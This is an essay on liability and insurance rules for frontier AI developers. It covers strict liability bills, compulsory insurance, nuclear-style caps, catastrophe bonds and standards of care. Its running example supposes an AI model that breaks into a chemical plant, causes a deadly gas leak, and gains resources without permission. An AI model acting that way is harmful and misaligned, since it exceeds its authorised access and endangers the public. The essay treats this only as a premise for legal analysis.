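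Tsalidis defends the exemption on the grounds that deployers have limited ability to test or safeguard the models they use, and that developers routinely pass liability on to them by contract. A hospital, for example, can't retrain a model that breaks into other people's computers. The Institute for Law & AI similarly wants those best able to protect and compensate victims to be responsible for preventing malicious use, though it thinks some deployers have that ability too. Having one main payer also saves the families from a long argument about which company was in charge of the model. The developer can recover some of the cost by charging more for dangerous uses.

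But a deployer may control what makes an accident likely. The developer might not know, for example, that a customer leaves the model unattended overnight. The customer profits from doing so, and the benefit principle applies to its profits as well. In a negligence suit, the families can recover only for carelessness they can prove. The threat of such a suit gives a careful business little reason to consider whether to use the model for this task at all.

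The exemption matters most when the developer runs out of money. If the deployer were an oil company worth $300 billion, it could cover the missing $60 billion, but the families could make it pay only under some other law, probably by proving it was negligent.

The Future of Life Institute takes a different approach in its companion bill on defective models, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026). According to the institute's summary (2026), developers, distributors and deployers can all be jointly liable under the bill, with each one's share based on its actual contribution to the harm.

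Under the *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, a deployer facing a claim could ask for dismissal if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A law on catastrophes could adopt a similar compromise, exempting careful deployers only while the developer can pay in full. Large customers would then have a reason to check a developer's finances before connecting its model to anything dangerous. The law would need to cap what a careful deployer could owe, so that a small business wouldn't be ruined by a model it couldn't test.

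### Who gets paid first

The model bill lets victims sue individually or as a class, and it lets a state's attorney general seek civil penalties. These can't exceed $5 million per violation unless the harm involves critical infrastructure, in which case there is no limit. Since the developer can't pay everyone, a very large penalty could take money that the victims need, so a legislature should require that victims be paid before penalties.

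Victims also compete with one another for the $40 billion available, and the bill sets no order of priority. Suppose deaths and injuries account for $10 billion of the $100 billion loss, and property and lost business account for $90 billion. If everyone receives the same fraction, the injured and bereaved get $4 billion. If they come first, they get the full $10 billion, and the others get $30 billion, or 33 cents for each dollar lost instead of 40. Putting them first seems clearly better, because a family that has lost its main earner usually needs the money more urgently than a company with a damaged warehouse, and the company is more likely to have insurance.

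### The law in December 2026

In the United States, victims still rely mainly on ordinary negligence and product liability law. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI czar David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt those laws cover rogue agents. The White House's proposal is a set of safety commitments that AI executives signed in late September. President Trump called them "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), but a moral obligation is unlikely to help a victim in court.

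Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want Congress to go further. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and apply criminal penalties for hacking to both. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so this liability wouldn't reach the careful developer in the example. In early October, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) described the bill as planned, but *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced it.

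The law professor Paul Ohm recommended a stricter rule to Hawley's subcommittee. LaCasse reports that Ohm favours strict liability for both developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. That rule would cover the gas leak even if it had killed only one person.

In the House, Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. It is a discussion draft, open for comment before formal introduction as a bill. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). An earlier Senate discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring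 Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

Congress has enacted none of these proposals, and bills still pending when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. Hujber describes another proposal, a federal act that would override state laws on the development of AI models but preserve common law remedies, which judges develop case by case. Under that act, the Future of Life Institute's bill might have no effect in a state that passed it, but a judge there could still declare frontier models abnormally dangerous and impose strict liability.

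The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People injured by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence, and no minimum number of deaths applies. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect if the claimant shows that it is likely. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their national laws, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date.

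Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A model that breaks into a chemical plant would probably fail this test. But the developer can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The American model bill doesn't offer this defence. The directive also compensates only individuals, which might exclude much of the example's $100 billion. It doesn't apply to businesses that merely use a product, so European victims of a careless deployer also have to rely on other law.

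### Harm that nobody can compensate

Under all these laws, payment comes after the harm, too late for the 200 people who died in the example. A much worse disaster might leave no solvent developer, no working court or no survivors. A law that promised full compensation for human extinction would give developers no extra reason to avoid it, because nobody would be left to collect.

Officials could use powers to stop a release, and the law professor Gabriel Weil thinks lawsuits can help too. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil 2026) calls for three changes that would make AI companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In 2024 he proposed that courts award punitive damages, beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that a developer was taking an uninsurable risk. The developer would then pay in advance for the expected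 harm from a larger accident, whose damages it could never cover.

Suppose the weakness that could cause the gas leak also creates a 1-in-50 chance each year of a smaller accident, in which the model does $50 million of damage to a plant and hurts nobody. The gas leak has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year, and the developer couldn't pay $60 billion of the loss, so the expected shortfall is $60 million a year. To charge the developer for that shortfall through the smaller accident, a court would have to award $60 million × 50 = $3 billion on top of the $50 million.

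Without the extra damages, halving the chance of the gas leak would save the developer only $20 million a year, because it can't lose more than its $40 billion, so it would have no financial reason to spend $30 million on the precaution. If the precaution also halves the chance of the smaller accident, the extra damages add $30 million a year to the saving, and the precaution becomes worthwhile.

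This works only if the same precaution prevents both small and large accidents. If the developer could prevent the small ones while leaving a large one as likely as before, it would avoid the extra damages without making anyone near the plant much safer.

The developer would complain that it was paying $3 billion for deaths that never happened, and American constitutional law partly supports this complaint. The Supreme Court has held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be acceptable, and that juries may not use them to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Here the ratio is 60 to 1. A legislature could call the extra sum a charge for risk instead of a punishment, but the courts might not accept that label.

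McCarthy's theory gives a better answer on fairness, because the developer did impose the risk and the small accident is just an occasion to collect what the developer already owed. But on that theory, the $3 billion belongs to everyone who was at risk. The plant's owner has already received $50 million for the damage and has no obvious claim to the rest, so the money should go into a fund for the victims of later accidents.

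Equally careful developers would still pay very different amounts, since only the unlucky ones have small accidents. Charging each of them $60 million a year would be fairer, but somebody would have to estimate the risk of every model in advance. Under Weil's proposal, courts would at least have evidence from an actual accident, though their estimates could still be badly wrong. If the annual chance of the small accident was actually 1 in 5, the correct award would be $300 million, not $3 billion.

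The extra damages also can't exceed what the developer owns. At odds of 1 in 50, even an award that took all $40 billion would cost it only $800 million a year on average. Suppose a model had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people. Even at only $1 million per life, the expected loss would be $8 billion a year, ten times the most the developer could pay on average under Weil's method.

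## Requiring insurance

The developer in the example can lose only the $40 billion it owns, so the risk of an accident costs it an average of $40 million a year rather than the full $100 million. The $30 million precaution would save society $50 million a year but save the developer only $20 million, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. The threat of a larger court judgment wouldn't change this, because the developer couldn't pay it.

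Suppose instead that an insurer covers the whole $100 billion at a fair premium, meaning one equal to the expected loss. The developer pays a premium of $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it. Spending $30 million on the precaution saves the developer $50 million, so the precaution is worth buying.

The developer wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, since it would pay $100 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $40 million. Most of the extra money would protect other people, so a legislature has to require the policy. The legislature must also make the developer liable, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. The Institute for Law & AI warns in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that insurance probably won't work without liability.

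### Premiums for accidents that never happen

A developer may pay premiums for decades without ever hurting anyone, so a duty to insure must be justified by something other than McMahan's argument about the driver.

A simpler argument is that you may impose a risk only if you can pay for the harm it might cause. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, points out that drivers, contractors and nuclear operators all have to show that they can do this. Suppose you borrow a friend's $100,000 violin and promise to replace it if anything happens to it, though you have only $40,000 and no insurance. You have treated her badly even if you return it undamaged. The people near the chemical plant have a stronger complaint than she does, because nobody asked them before putting them at risk.

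On this view, a developer that never has an accident still gets something for its premiums, because paying them is part of what entitles it to run the model. This fits Quong's suggestion that a reliable duty to pay can help make a dangerous activity permissible.

However, the argument requires only that the developer be able to pay, and insurance is one way to ensure that. The Code of Federal Regulations allows the operator of an American nuclear reactor to prove that it has adequate resources of its own instead of buying insurance. A developer with $500 billion could fairly ask for the same treatment, provided the money would still be available after an accident.

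That condition matters for AI companies because, as Cristian Trout observes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), AI startups' assets are mostly intangible or consist of staff, who can leave. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that would benefit if developers had to buy insurance, though he finished this research before he joined and the company didn't fund it.

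Trout would go further and stop even the richest developers from insuring themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because he thinks an outside insurer would make them more careful. His rule is fair only if that is true. The argument about the violin doesn't support it, since a captive with enough money can pay the victims as well as anyone.

### Small developers

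Suppose a developer with only $1 billion runs the same model. Without insurance, its expected loss from the accident is $1 million a year, but a fair premium for full cover is still $100 million. If it had to buy that cover, it would probably have to close or do something safer.

Weil thinks that if a company has to slow down or change direction because it can't afford the premium, "that is the system working". He seems to be right about this company, which looked profitable only because other people were bearing $99 million a year of its expected costs. We likewise require small haulage firms to have insurance even when it is expensive.

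The objection is stronger when the premium is much higher than the risk justifies. Insurers charge extra when they can't tell how dangerous something is. Weil welcomes this as a tax on opacity, because a developer can lower its premium by letting insurers examine its systems. But an insurer may not bother to examine a small customer properly. If it wrongly guesses that the annual chance of the accident is 1 in 100, it will charge $1 billion, and a careful company may close because of the insurer's mistake. Rich rivals could avoid being overcharged in this way by using captives, which is another of Trout's reasons for banning them.

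A legislature could reduce this problem by tying the required cover to what a developer's models can do. A small company whose models could break into a chemical plant would need as much cover as a large one, while a company whose models couldn't would need little. Trout similarly suggests that the required cover could rise with a developer's level of activity.

### The nuclear model

Trout set out a fuller scheme in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), based on the rules for nuclear power. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable for them, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Their liability would be exclusive, so victims could not claim from anyone else.

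Exclusive liability and the cap exist partly to make insurance available. If only the developer can be held liable, insurers don't have to worry that one accident will produce claims under dozens of other policies. The cap keeps premiums affordable. Trout doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make developers more careful, though it might make them scale back their activity.

He also expects insurance to correct for developers' optimism. The developers that race ahead fastest are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium replaces their guess with the estimate of an insurer, which loses money if it is wrong.

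But exclusive liability disadvantages victims, because nobody could sue the business that left the model unattended, however rich or careless it was. That is a reasonable trade only if the compulsory insurance is large.

It would also be harder to say which events count as an insurable "AI incident", and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over this. A reactor is in a known place, and everyone can agree that it has melted down. But a model may have been only one of several causes of a gas leak, and it may be impossible to tell from the logs how much it contributed.

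The American version of the nuclear scheme is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to the end of 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes how it works. The owners of each reactor site buy $500 million of private insurance, for an average premium of about $1.5 million in 2025. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all 95 participating reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. This second layer is worth about $15 billion, and a 5% surcharge can bring total coverage to just over $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress has promised only to decide whether more relief is needed.

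The Code of Federal Regulations, as it stood in August 2026, limits what operators can be charged to $24,714,000 per reactor in any one year, so collecting their full shares would take more than six years.

The first layer worked well after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't use, which some did. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million available at the time. The scheme has not been tested by a much larger accident.

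### Whether a cap is a subsidy

Suppose Congress capped the example developer's liability at $16 billion. The victims would receive $16 billion instead of $40 billion, and the developer's shareholders would keep the other $24 billion. The cap would be worth an average of $24 million a year to the shareholders, and the people at risk would bear that cost without being asked whether they want to support the AI industry.

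Trout replies that there is already a cap, because a bankrupt company can't pay. He would set the legal cap well above what developers could pay by themselves and require insurance to make up the difference. Suppose a developer has $40 billion in assets, the cap is $60 billion, and the developer must carry $20 billion of insurance that pays out first. If an accident does at least $60 billion of harm, the victims receive $60 billion instead of $40 billion. They lose nothing to the cap, since there is no more money to collect.

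A cap subsidizes the developer only if it is lower than what victims could otherwise have recovered. A fixed cap can easily become a subsidy as companies grow. If the developer's assets rose to $200 billion, the $60 billion cap would cost the victims $40 billion. It would be better to cap only the insurer's payment and let victims claim the rest from the developer's own assets.

Somebody still has to bear the last $40 billion. Trout suggests that the government could openly act as the insurer of last resort and charge developers a premium based on their risk. For this layer, a fair premium would be $40 million a year, or $20 million with the precaution. If the government provided the cover free, taxpayers would subsidize the developer. That is fairer than making victims do so, because taxpayers as a group share in the benefits of AI, but the developer would have no reason to reduce this part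 of the risk.

### Whether insurers prevent accidents

The precaution was worth buying under full insurance because the insurer halved the premium for a developer that adopted it. If the insurer charges $100 million either way, the precaution saves the developer nothing. The developer wouldn't buy even a $10 million version, though it would have done so when it was uninsured and had $40 billion at stake. Economists call this tendency to take less care when someone else will pay moral hazard. So compulsory insurance can make the developer more or less careful, depending on whether the insurer checks the developer's precautions and sets the premium accordingly.

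In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will notice how careful an AI company is. They summarise an August 2025 paper on the history of cybersecurity insurance. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers had little data, and attackers kept changing their methods. Most insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires, which might show that a company encrypted its files but not whether it did so properly. They then set most premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid as much as before.

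Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) describes a 2012 meeting at which the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand the cyber insurance market, because it believed insurers would spread good security practices. The market grew, but the practices mostly didn't spread. Insurers didn't foresee the sharp rise in 2019 and 2020 in claims for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and they responded by doubling or tripling many premiums.

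Insurers sometimes even made it harder to learn from attacks. The lawyers they supplied didn't always want investigators to record which safeguards had failed, because a plaintiff might get hold of the report. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to reduce their customers' liability in similar ways without reducing the danger, and would prefer governments to require reports, audits and tests in advance.

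Trout thinks the result depends on the kind of risk. He first asks why a company takes too little care, and then whether an insurer has the means and the motive to correct that. Insurers can help least when a product hurts the people who buy it, because customers avoid dangerous products anyway. They can help most with rare, enormous accidents that hurt strangers, such as the gas leak.

He supports this with case studies of how insurers have priced disasters. A 1981 study calculated from nuclear premiums that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 years of operation. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a later review of incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Life insurers, who had modelled epidemics, coped fairly well with COVID-19, but insurers who covered businesses against interruption hadn't considered long lockdowns and lost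 heavily. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion, they usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge.

Trout concludes that insurers price dangers well only once they have recognised them. This is encouraging for an accident like the gas leak, since models have already broken into other companies' systems and insurers can recognise the danger. But pricing a danger correctly doesn't necessarily reduce it. An insurer can charge careless drivers the right amount as a group without making any of them drive better.

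The evidence on prevention is thinner. The company that insures American reactors against claims by outsiders employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it thinks less safe. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout reports that serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold, and gives insurers much of the credit. But a strict federal regulator also oversaw the plants and an industry body inspected them, so it is hard to know how much credit insurers deserve. Research on environmental damage is more directly relevant. Trout cites studies finding that companies with few assets do take less care, and cites Judson Boomhower's study of drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can help.

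Trout attributes the surge in cyber losses in 2020 and 2021 to the sudden shift to working from home during the pandemic. He adds that cyber insurance has usually been profitable, and that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on certain controls. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crude premiums can keep insurers solvent, so the profits don't count against their argument. The scanning is a better reply to them, if insurers keep doing it and if someone can invent an equivalent for frontier models.

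His best reply is that even a crude premium discourages companies from too much risky activity. Suppose the developer expects to earn $70 million a year from running its model, before the cost of accidents. Without insurance, it expects to lose only $40 million to accidents, so it goes ahead even though the expected harm to everyone is $100 million. A $100 million premium would stop it, even if the insurer knew nothing about its safeguards.

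A frontier insurer would also have only a few customers. An insurer with $20 billion at stake in the example expects to pay out $20 million a year, so a $5 million inspection is worth its cost if it leads to changes that cut the risk by more than a quarter. A cyber insurer with thousands of small customers can't spend that much on each.

This makes Trout's view plausible for the largest developers, but it is still mostly a prediction, and there is no agreement yet on which safeguards work best. It would be unwise to drop safety rules in the hope that insurers will replace them, and Trout doesn't claim that insurance can fully substitute for regulation. The evidence also seems too weak to justify banning captives that have enough money to pay claims, though it is good enough to support compulsory insurance for developers that can't pay, who owe their potential victims a better guarantee of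 payment anyway.

### What insurers will sell

Insurers are currently trying to cover less AI risk. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of these requests. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that more insurers were seeking to use the standard exclusions by July.

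Some exclusions are very broad. The think tank CSIS, in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, quotes one insurer's exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Not every insurer permitted to exclude AI will do so, and AIG says it has no current plans to. But if the business that left the model unattended has such an exclusion in its policy, it may also be unable to pay the victims.

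Insurers normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times. They are understandably nervous because thousands of companies may use the same model, and one flaw could harm them all at once.

Frontier developers can buy only a little cover. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which is 0.3% of the loss in the example. Trout estimates that no company in any industry has more than $20 billion of cover in total, and he expects insurers to cap AI catastrophe cover somewhere above $500 million unless the government intervenes.

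These limits affect whether the precaution is worth buying. If a policy pays first and the developer's own assets pay next, $20 billion of cover raises the amount at stake from $40 billion to $60 billion. At a fair premium, the precaution then saves the developer $30 million a year, exactly what it costs. Trout's proposed law would require only about $2 billion or more of cover. At $2 billion, the precaution saves $21 million a year, less than it costs, so the policy would lead the developer to take it only if the insurer made it a condition of cover.

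If no insurer will sell the required cover, the law amounts to a ban. Weil's remark about the system working doesn't apply here, because insurers might refuse to cover a developer at any price solely for lack of capital, however safe its model was. As a remedy, Trout proposes that the government threaten to make insurers sell the cover jointly, through a pool like the one for nuclear power.

### Bonds and mutual insurance

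Investors could supply some of the missing money through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) explains how they might work for AI. A developer sets up a separate legal entity, investors put money into it, and the developer pays them interest each year. If a defined disaster happens, the money goes toward the losses instead of back to the investors. Because the cash is set aside in advance, a bond can't become judgment-proof as a developer can.

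The hard part is defining the disaster that triggers payment. Investors could pay only after a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow. They could instead pay as soon as something measurable happens, such as a model gaining access to a certain amount of resources without permission. But that event might hurt no one, and a disaster such as a gas leak might happen without it.

AI Frontiers expects the bonds to be expensive. It assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want another four to six times that for taking such an uncertain risk. The developer would therefore pay between 2% + (4 × 2%) = 10% and 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14% of the amount raised each year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, together they could raise $350–500 million, and AI Frontiers thinks the market might later reach $3–5 billion. Even $5 billion is only a twentieth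 of the loss in the example. The bonds could still help pay victims quickly, and they might cost less for developers that did well in independent safety assessments.

Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, because frontier developers understand each other's technology better than an ordinary insurer does, and each would lose money if another member were careless. The nuclear industry shows how strong the resulting pressure on members can be. Members of its mutual must join an inspection body, which once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by telling the company's board and the federal regulator about warnings the utility had ignored.

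Like Handfield and Pisciotta's fund, a mutual of AI developers would run short of money if an accident came early. With five members like the developer in the example, each paying a fair premium of $100 million a year, it would take 200 years to save $100 billion. If an accident costing that much happened sooner, the mutual would have to ask its members for the rest.

### Charging rivals

Friedman, in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), would require all frontier developers, whether or not they had formed a mutual, to cover the remaining damages if one of them caused a catastrophe it couldn't fully pay for. For example, if $60 billion were left after the developer had paid everything it had, four equal rivals would pay $15 billion each.

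The developer that causes the accident still loses only $40 billion, so the precaution saves it only $20 million a year. But its rivals now save $30 million a year between them if it adopts the precaution. They could pay it $15 million a year to do so, and all five would be better off. Or all five could agree to adopt the precaution. Each would then spend $30 million a year and save $50 million: $20 million from its own lower risk and $30 million from the lower risk of the other four. Friedman hopes for agreements like this, and would exempt them from competition law if necessary.

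He recognises that sharing the loss could also make developers careless, since their rivals would help to pay. His simplest remedy is to charge the rivals only after the responsible developer has run out of money, so that the developer has as much to lose as it would without sharing.

Charging the rivals is less clearly fair. Keating defended strict liability partly because it makes an enterprise pay only for harm its own activities cause, and the rivals didn't release any gas. They might compare themselves to a careful driver billed for a stranger's crash.

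But if all five developers run the same risk, luck decides which of them has the accident. Each exposes other people to $60 million a year of expected harm that it could never pay for. Under Friedman's rule, each also expects to pay $60 million a year toward the accidents of the other four. On average, each therefore pays for exactly the risk it imposes, although it pays when someone else's model fails. Handfield and Pisciotta's rule that everyone who imposes a risk should contribute its expected cost rests on this reasoning, which seems a good answer to the rivals as long as they knew the rule in advance.

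The answer depends on the risks being equal. Suppose one rival has adopted the precaution and the other three haven't. It is half as dangerous as each of them, so it should pay half as much. Of the $60 billion, it would pay about $8.6 billion and the others about $17.1 billion each. Friedman wants shares to reflect riskiness, but the measures he mentions are computing power, model size and AI revenue. None of these would change when a developer adopted the precaution, so careful developers would subsidise careless ones, much as companies with good security did under crude cyber premiums.

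It would also be unfair to charge a company for a danger it cannot discover or reduce. Developers keep their models secret from one another, so a law that makes them pay for each other's accidents should also let them, or an inspector they trust, see each other's safety tests. A mutual insurer could make this access a condition of membership.

Nuclear power is a partial precedent, because the operators of all large American reactors share equally the cost of damage that exceeds one site's insurance (Congressional Research Service, 2025). But $158 million per reactor is a much smaller burden than $15 billion for a company with $40 billion. A legislature could ease that burden by letting rivals pay $1.5 billion a year for ten years while the government advanced the money to the victims. The nuclear rules already let the government pay a charge that an operator has failed to pay and then claim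 the money from the operator's property.

Commercial insurance would reduce the rivals' bills too. If the developer carried $20 billion of cover, $40 billion would be left, or $10 billion for each rival. Together the five developers and the insurer could then pay for the whole accident in the example. They couldn't pay for one that cost $1 trillion, since the developers have only $200 billion between them. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that liability gives developers no further reason to be careful about harm that no company or insurer could pay for. The people at risk of such harm have to rely on precautions that someone has already paid for.

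## Dividing the cost of precautions

Requiring a careful developer to insure or compensate the people it endangers takes some argument. Requiring it to take precautions is easier to justify, at least up to a point, because the activity is permissible only with due care. If due care includes the $30 million precaution, the developer was never entitled to run its model without it, so nobody has to show that the developer is liable in McMahan's sense before making it pay. Similarly, a driver who needs new brake pads must either buy them or not drive.

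Simons, in *Negligence*, takes a similar view of the law. He thinks our primary duty is to avoid acting negligently, and the duty to compensate is secondary. He judges care as of the moment of decision, before anyone knew how things would turn out. So a developer that skips a precaution it owed has already done wrong, even if its model never hurts anyone.

This argument covers only the care a developer owes. A developer can nearly always do more, such as test for another month or hire another hundred people to monitor its models. We need to know how much care is enough before we can decide who should pay for the rest.

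### How much care is enough

Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, finds three standards for precautions in American law. The cost-benefit standard, like the P × L > B formula for negligence, requires a precaution if its cost (B) is less than the expected loss it prevents (P × L). The feasibility standard requires people to reduce significant risks of death or devastating injury as far as they can without crippling the activity. The safe-level standard requires them to reduce these risks until no significant risk remains, whatever the cost.

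The cost-benefit standard therefore requires the $30 million precaution. Suppose the developer could then add a $40 million precaution that halved the annual chance of the accident again, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000. This would prevent only $25 million of expected losses a year, so the standard doesn't require it.

Under the feasibility standard, the answer depends on what the industry can afford. According to Keating, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, generally considers a rule affordable if complying costs less than 1% of an industry's revenue. It also looks at profits, and in one case it accepted a cost below 10% of them. Suppose the developer and its rivals each have $20 billion of revenue and $2 billion of profit a year. The two precautions together would cost each company 0.35% of its revenue and 3.5% of its profit, so the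 industry could easily afford both.

OSHA sometimes decides that a rule costs too much. It rejected a strict exposure limit for electroplating that would have cost the industry only 2.7% of its revenue but 65% of its profits. But a rule can be feasible even if it ruins companies that lag behind their competitors on safety, or requires technology that nobody has perfected. An American court upheld limits on coke-oven emissions that the most modern ovens met only a third of the time. Under the same standard, a developer couldn't refuse a safeguard merely because no company had made it work reliably yet.

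The safe-level standard needs a definition of "significant". One provision of the Clean Air Act sets a goal of keeping the most exposed person's added lifetime risk of cancer below one in a million. If the million people living near chemical plants share the danger from the developer's model equally, each person's chance of dying in the accident is 1 in 5 million per year, or 16 in a million over 80 years. The two precautions together reduce this to 4 in a million. That is still above one in a million, so the developer would have to find another precaution or stop.

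But if all 340 million Americans share the danger equally, each person's lifetime risk is only about 1 in 21 million before the developer takes any precautions. The one-in-a-million threshold then requires nothing of the developer, although the accident is just as likely and would still kill 200 people. This seems a serious defect in using individual risk to regulate AI disasters, which might happen almost anywhere. The feasibility standard has the same problem, because it also applies only to significant risks.

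Keating's partial answer is that significance isn't purely numerical. Even a tiny risk that a car will suddenly accelerate by itself is significant, because drivers reasonably expect that not to happen. People presumably also expect that no AI model will release poison gas on their street. This seems right, but it means that someone has to judge, without a formula, which risks are significant.

### Spending more to prevent deaths

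The best-known complaint about the cost-benefit standard concerns the Ford Pinto, a car with a vulnerable fuel tank. In the popular story, Ford calculated that strengthening the tanks of 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137.5 million and prevent $49.5 million of losses, including 180 deaths at $200,000 each, so it did nothing. According to Simons, the story is largely a myth, and Ford didn't rely on these figures when it decided against strengthening the tank. Even if the story were true, it would mostly show the danger of undervaluing lives. At $5 million each, the 180 deaths alone come to $900 million, and the cost-benefit standard would require the stronger tanks.

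Keating thinks that raising the price of a life solves only part of the problem. You can sensibly weigh your money against your safety when deciding whether to buy a collision-avoidance system for your own car, but a developer that skips a precaution keeps the money while other people bear the danger. The owner of the storm-tossed ship in Duluth could pay to rebuild the dock, so it was enough to treat the dock's owner fairly afterwards. Money can't repair a death, so fairness to people who might be killed requires taking more care beforehand.

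He draws on the philosopher T.M. Scanlon's example of a technician trapped under equipment during a televised football match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for a billion viewers. However many viewers there are, each loses only part of a match, so it seems wrong to add up their disappointments and leave him there. The cost of a precaution similarly falls on many shareholders and customers, none of whom loses anything comparable to a life.

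However, the feasibility standard can be extremely expensive. The $40 million precaution would prevent an average of one death every 20 years. Suppose, as before, that deaths and injuries make up a tenth of the $100 billion loss. Then $22.5 million of the $25 million the precaution saves each year is property and lost business. Subtracting that $22.5 million from the precaution's cost leaves $17.5 million a year spent on preventing deaths and injuries, or $350 million for each death prevented and the injuries prevented with it. That is 70 times the $5 million at which Keating values a life when he illustrates cost-benefit analysis. It would be hard to justify this spending to someone whose life a hospital could save for far less.

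The developer might not give the money to a hospital. The case for stopping at the cost-benefit standard when property is at stake also depends on someone replacing the property. An uninsured developer couldn't pay for most of the loss, and a family that loses its home and receives little for it is much worse off than the owner of the dock. So the developer should have to take more care if it is uninsured than if its victims can count on being paid.

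The law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner object that the feasibility standard requires too much in some cases and too little in others. A rich industry may have to spend a fortune on small improvements, while a struggling one may be allowed to leave a serious danger in place because removing it would be ruinous. Driesen (2019), in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation*, replies that Masur and Posner assume what they are trying to prove. This reply is fair if "too much" just means more than the cost-benefit standard requires. But the families near the plant could still complain that they are in the same danger whether the developer is rich or poor.

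Keating would spare an industry from ruin because we can't do without activities such as refining petroleum or milling cotton. This reason is weaker for frontier AI, because customers could use an older model if a developer couldn't afford to make its newest one safe. So there is a decent case for applying something like the safe-level standard to the most dangerous new abilities, even if that makes some models unprofitable.

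### Fried's objection

The law professor Barbara Fried doubts that critics of cost-benefit analysis have any workable standard of care. In *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2012), she separates two questions that she thinks they confuse. One is which risky acts to allow, and with what precautions. The other is who should bear the cost if someone gets hurt. She treats driving at 50 miles an hour and driving at 65 as different acts, and a theory of compensation can't determine which to allow.

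Many of the critics say that conduct is wrong if it harms someone and violates a duty of care. The harm condition is useless before we act, because nearly everything we do might hurt someone but none of it has done so yet. We then have only the duty of care to go by, which the critics either don't define or define as taking "reasonable" precautions. When they explain what "reasonable" means, they usually end up weighing costs against benefits.

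Fried imagines an AIDS vaccine that saves thousands of people in its first year and kills one. A court finds that the manufacturer violated a "duty not to injure". If the court means only that the manufacturer must compensate the victim's family, there is no difficulty. But if it means that the manufacturer should never have sold the vaccine, should the manufacturer now stop selling it and let thousands die?

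This is a good objection to the view that the developer simply has a duty not to release poison gas. The developer can't tell from that duty whether to buy the $40 million precaution.

The best reply is that regulators have used a rival standard for decades. Keating gives the example of cotton dust, which causes a disabling condition called brown lung disease. OSHA limited exposure to 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air. It rejected a limit of 100 because the industry didn't have the technology to meet it, and it allowed up to 750 in some weaving work because lower levels couldn't be reached even at enormous expense. Whether or not these limits were right, mill owners knew from them what they had to do, and OSHA set them without comparing the value of the workers' health with the cost of clean air.

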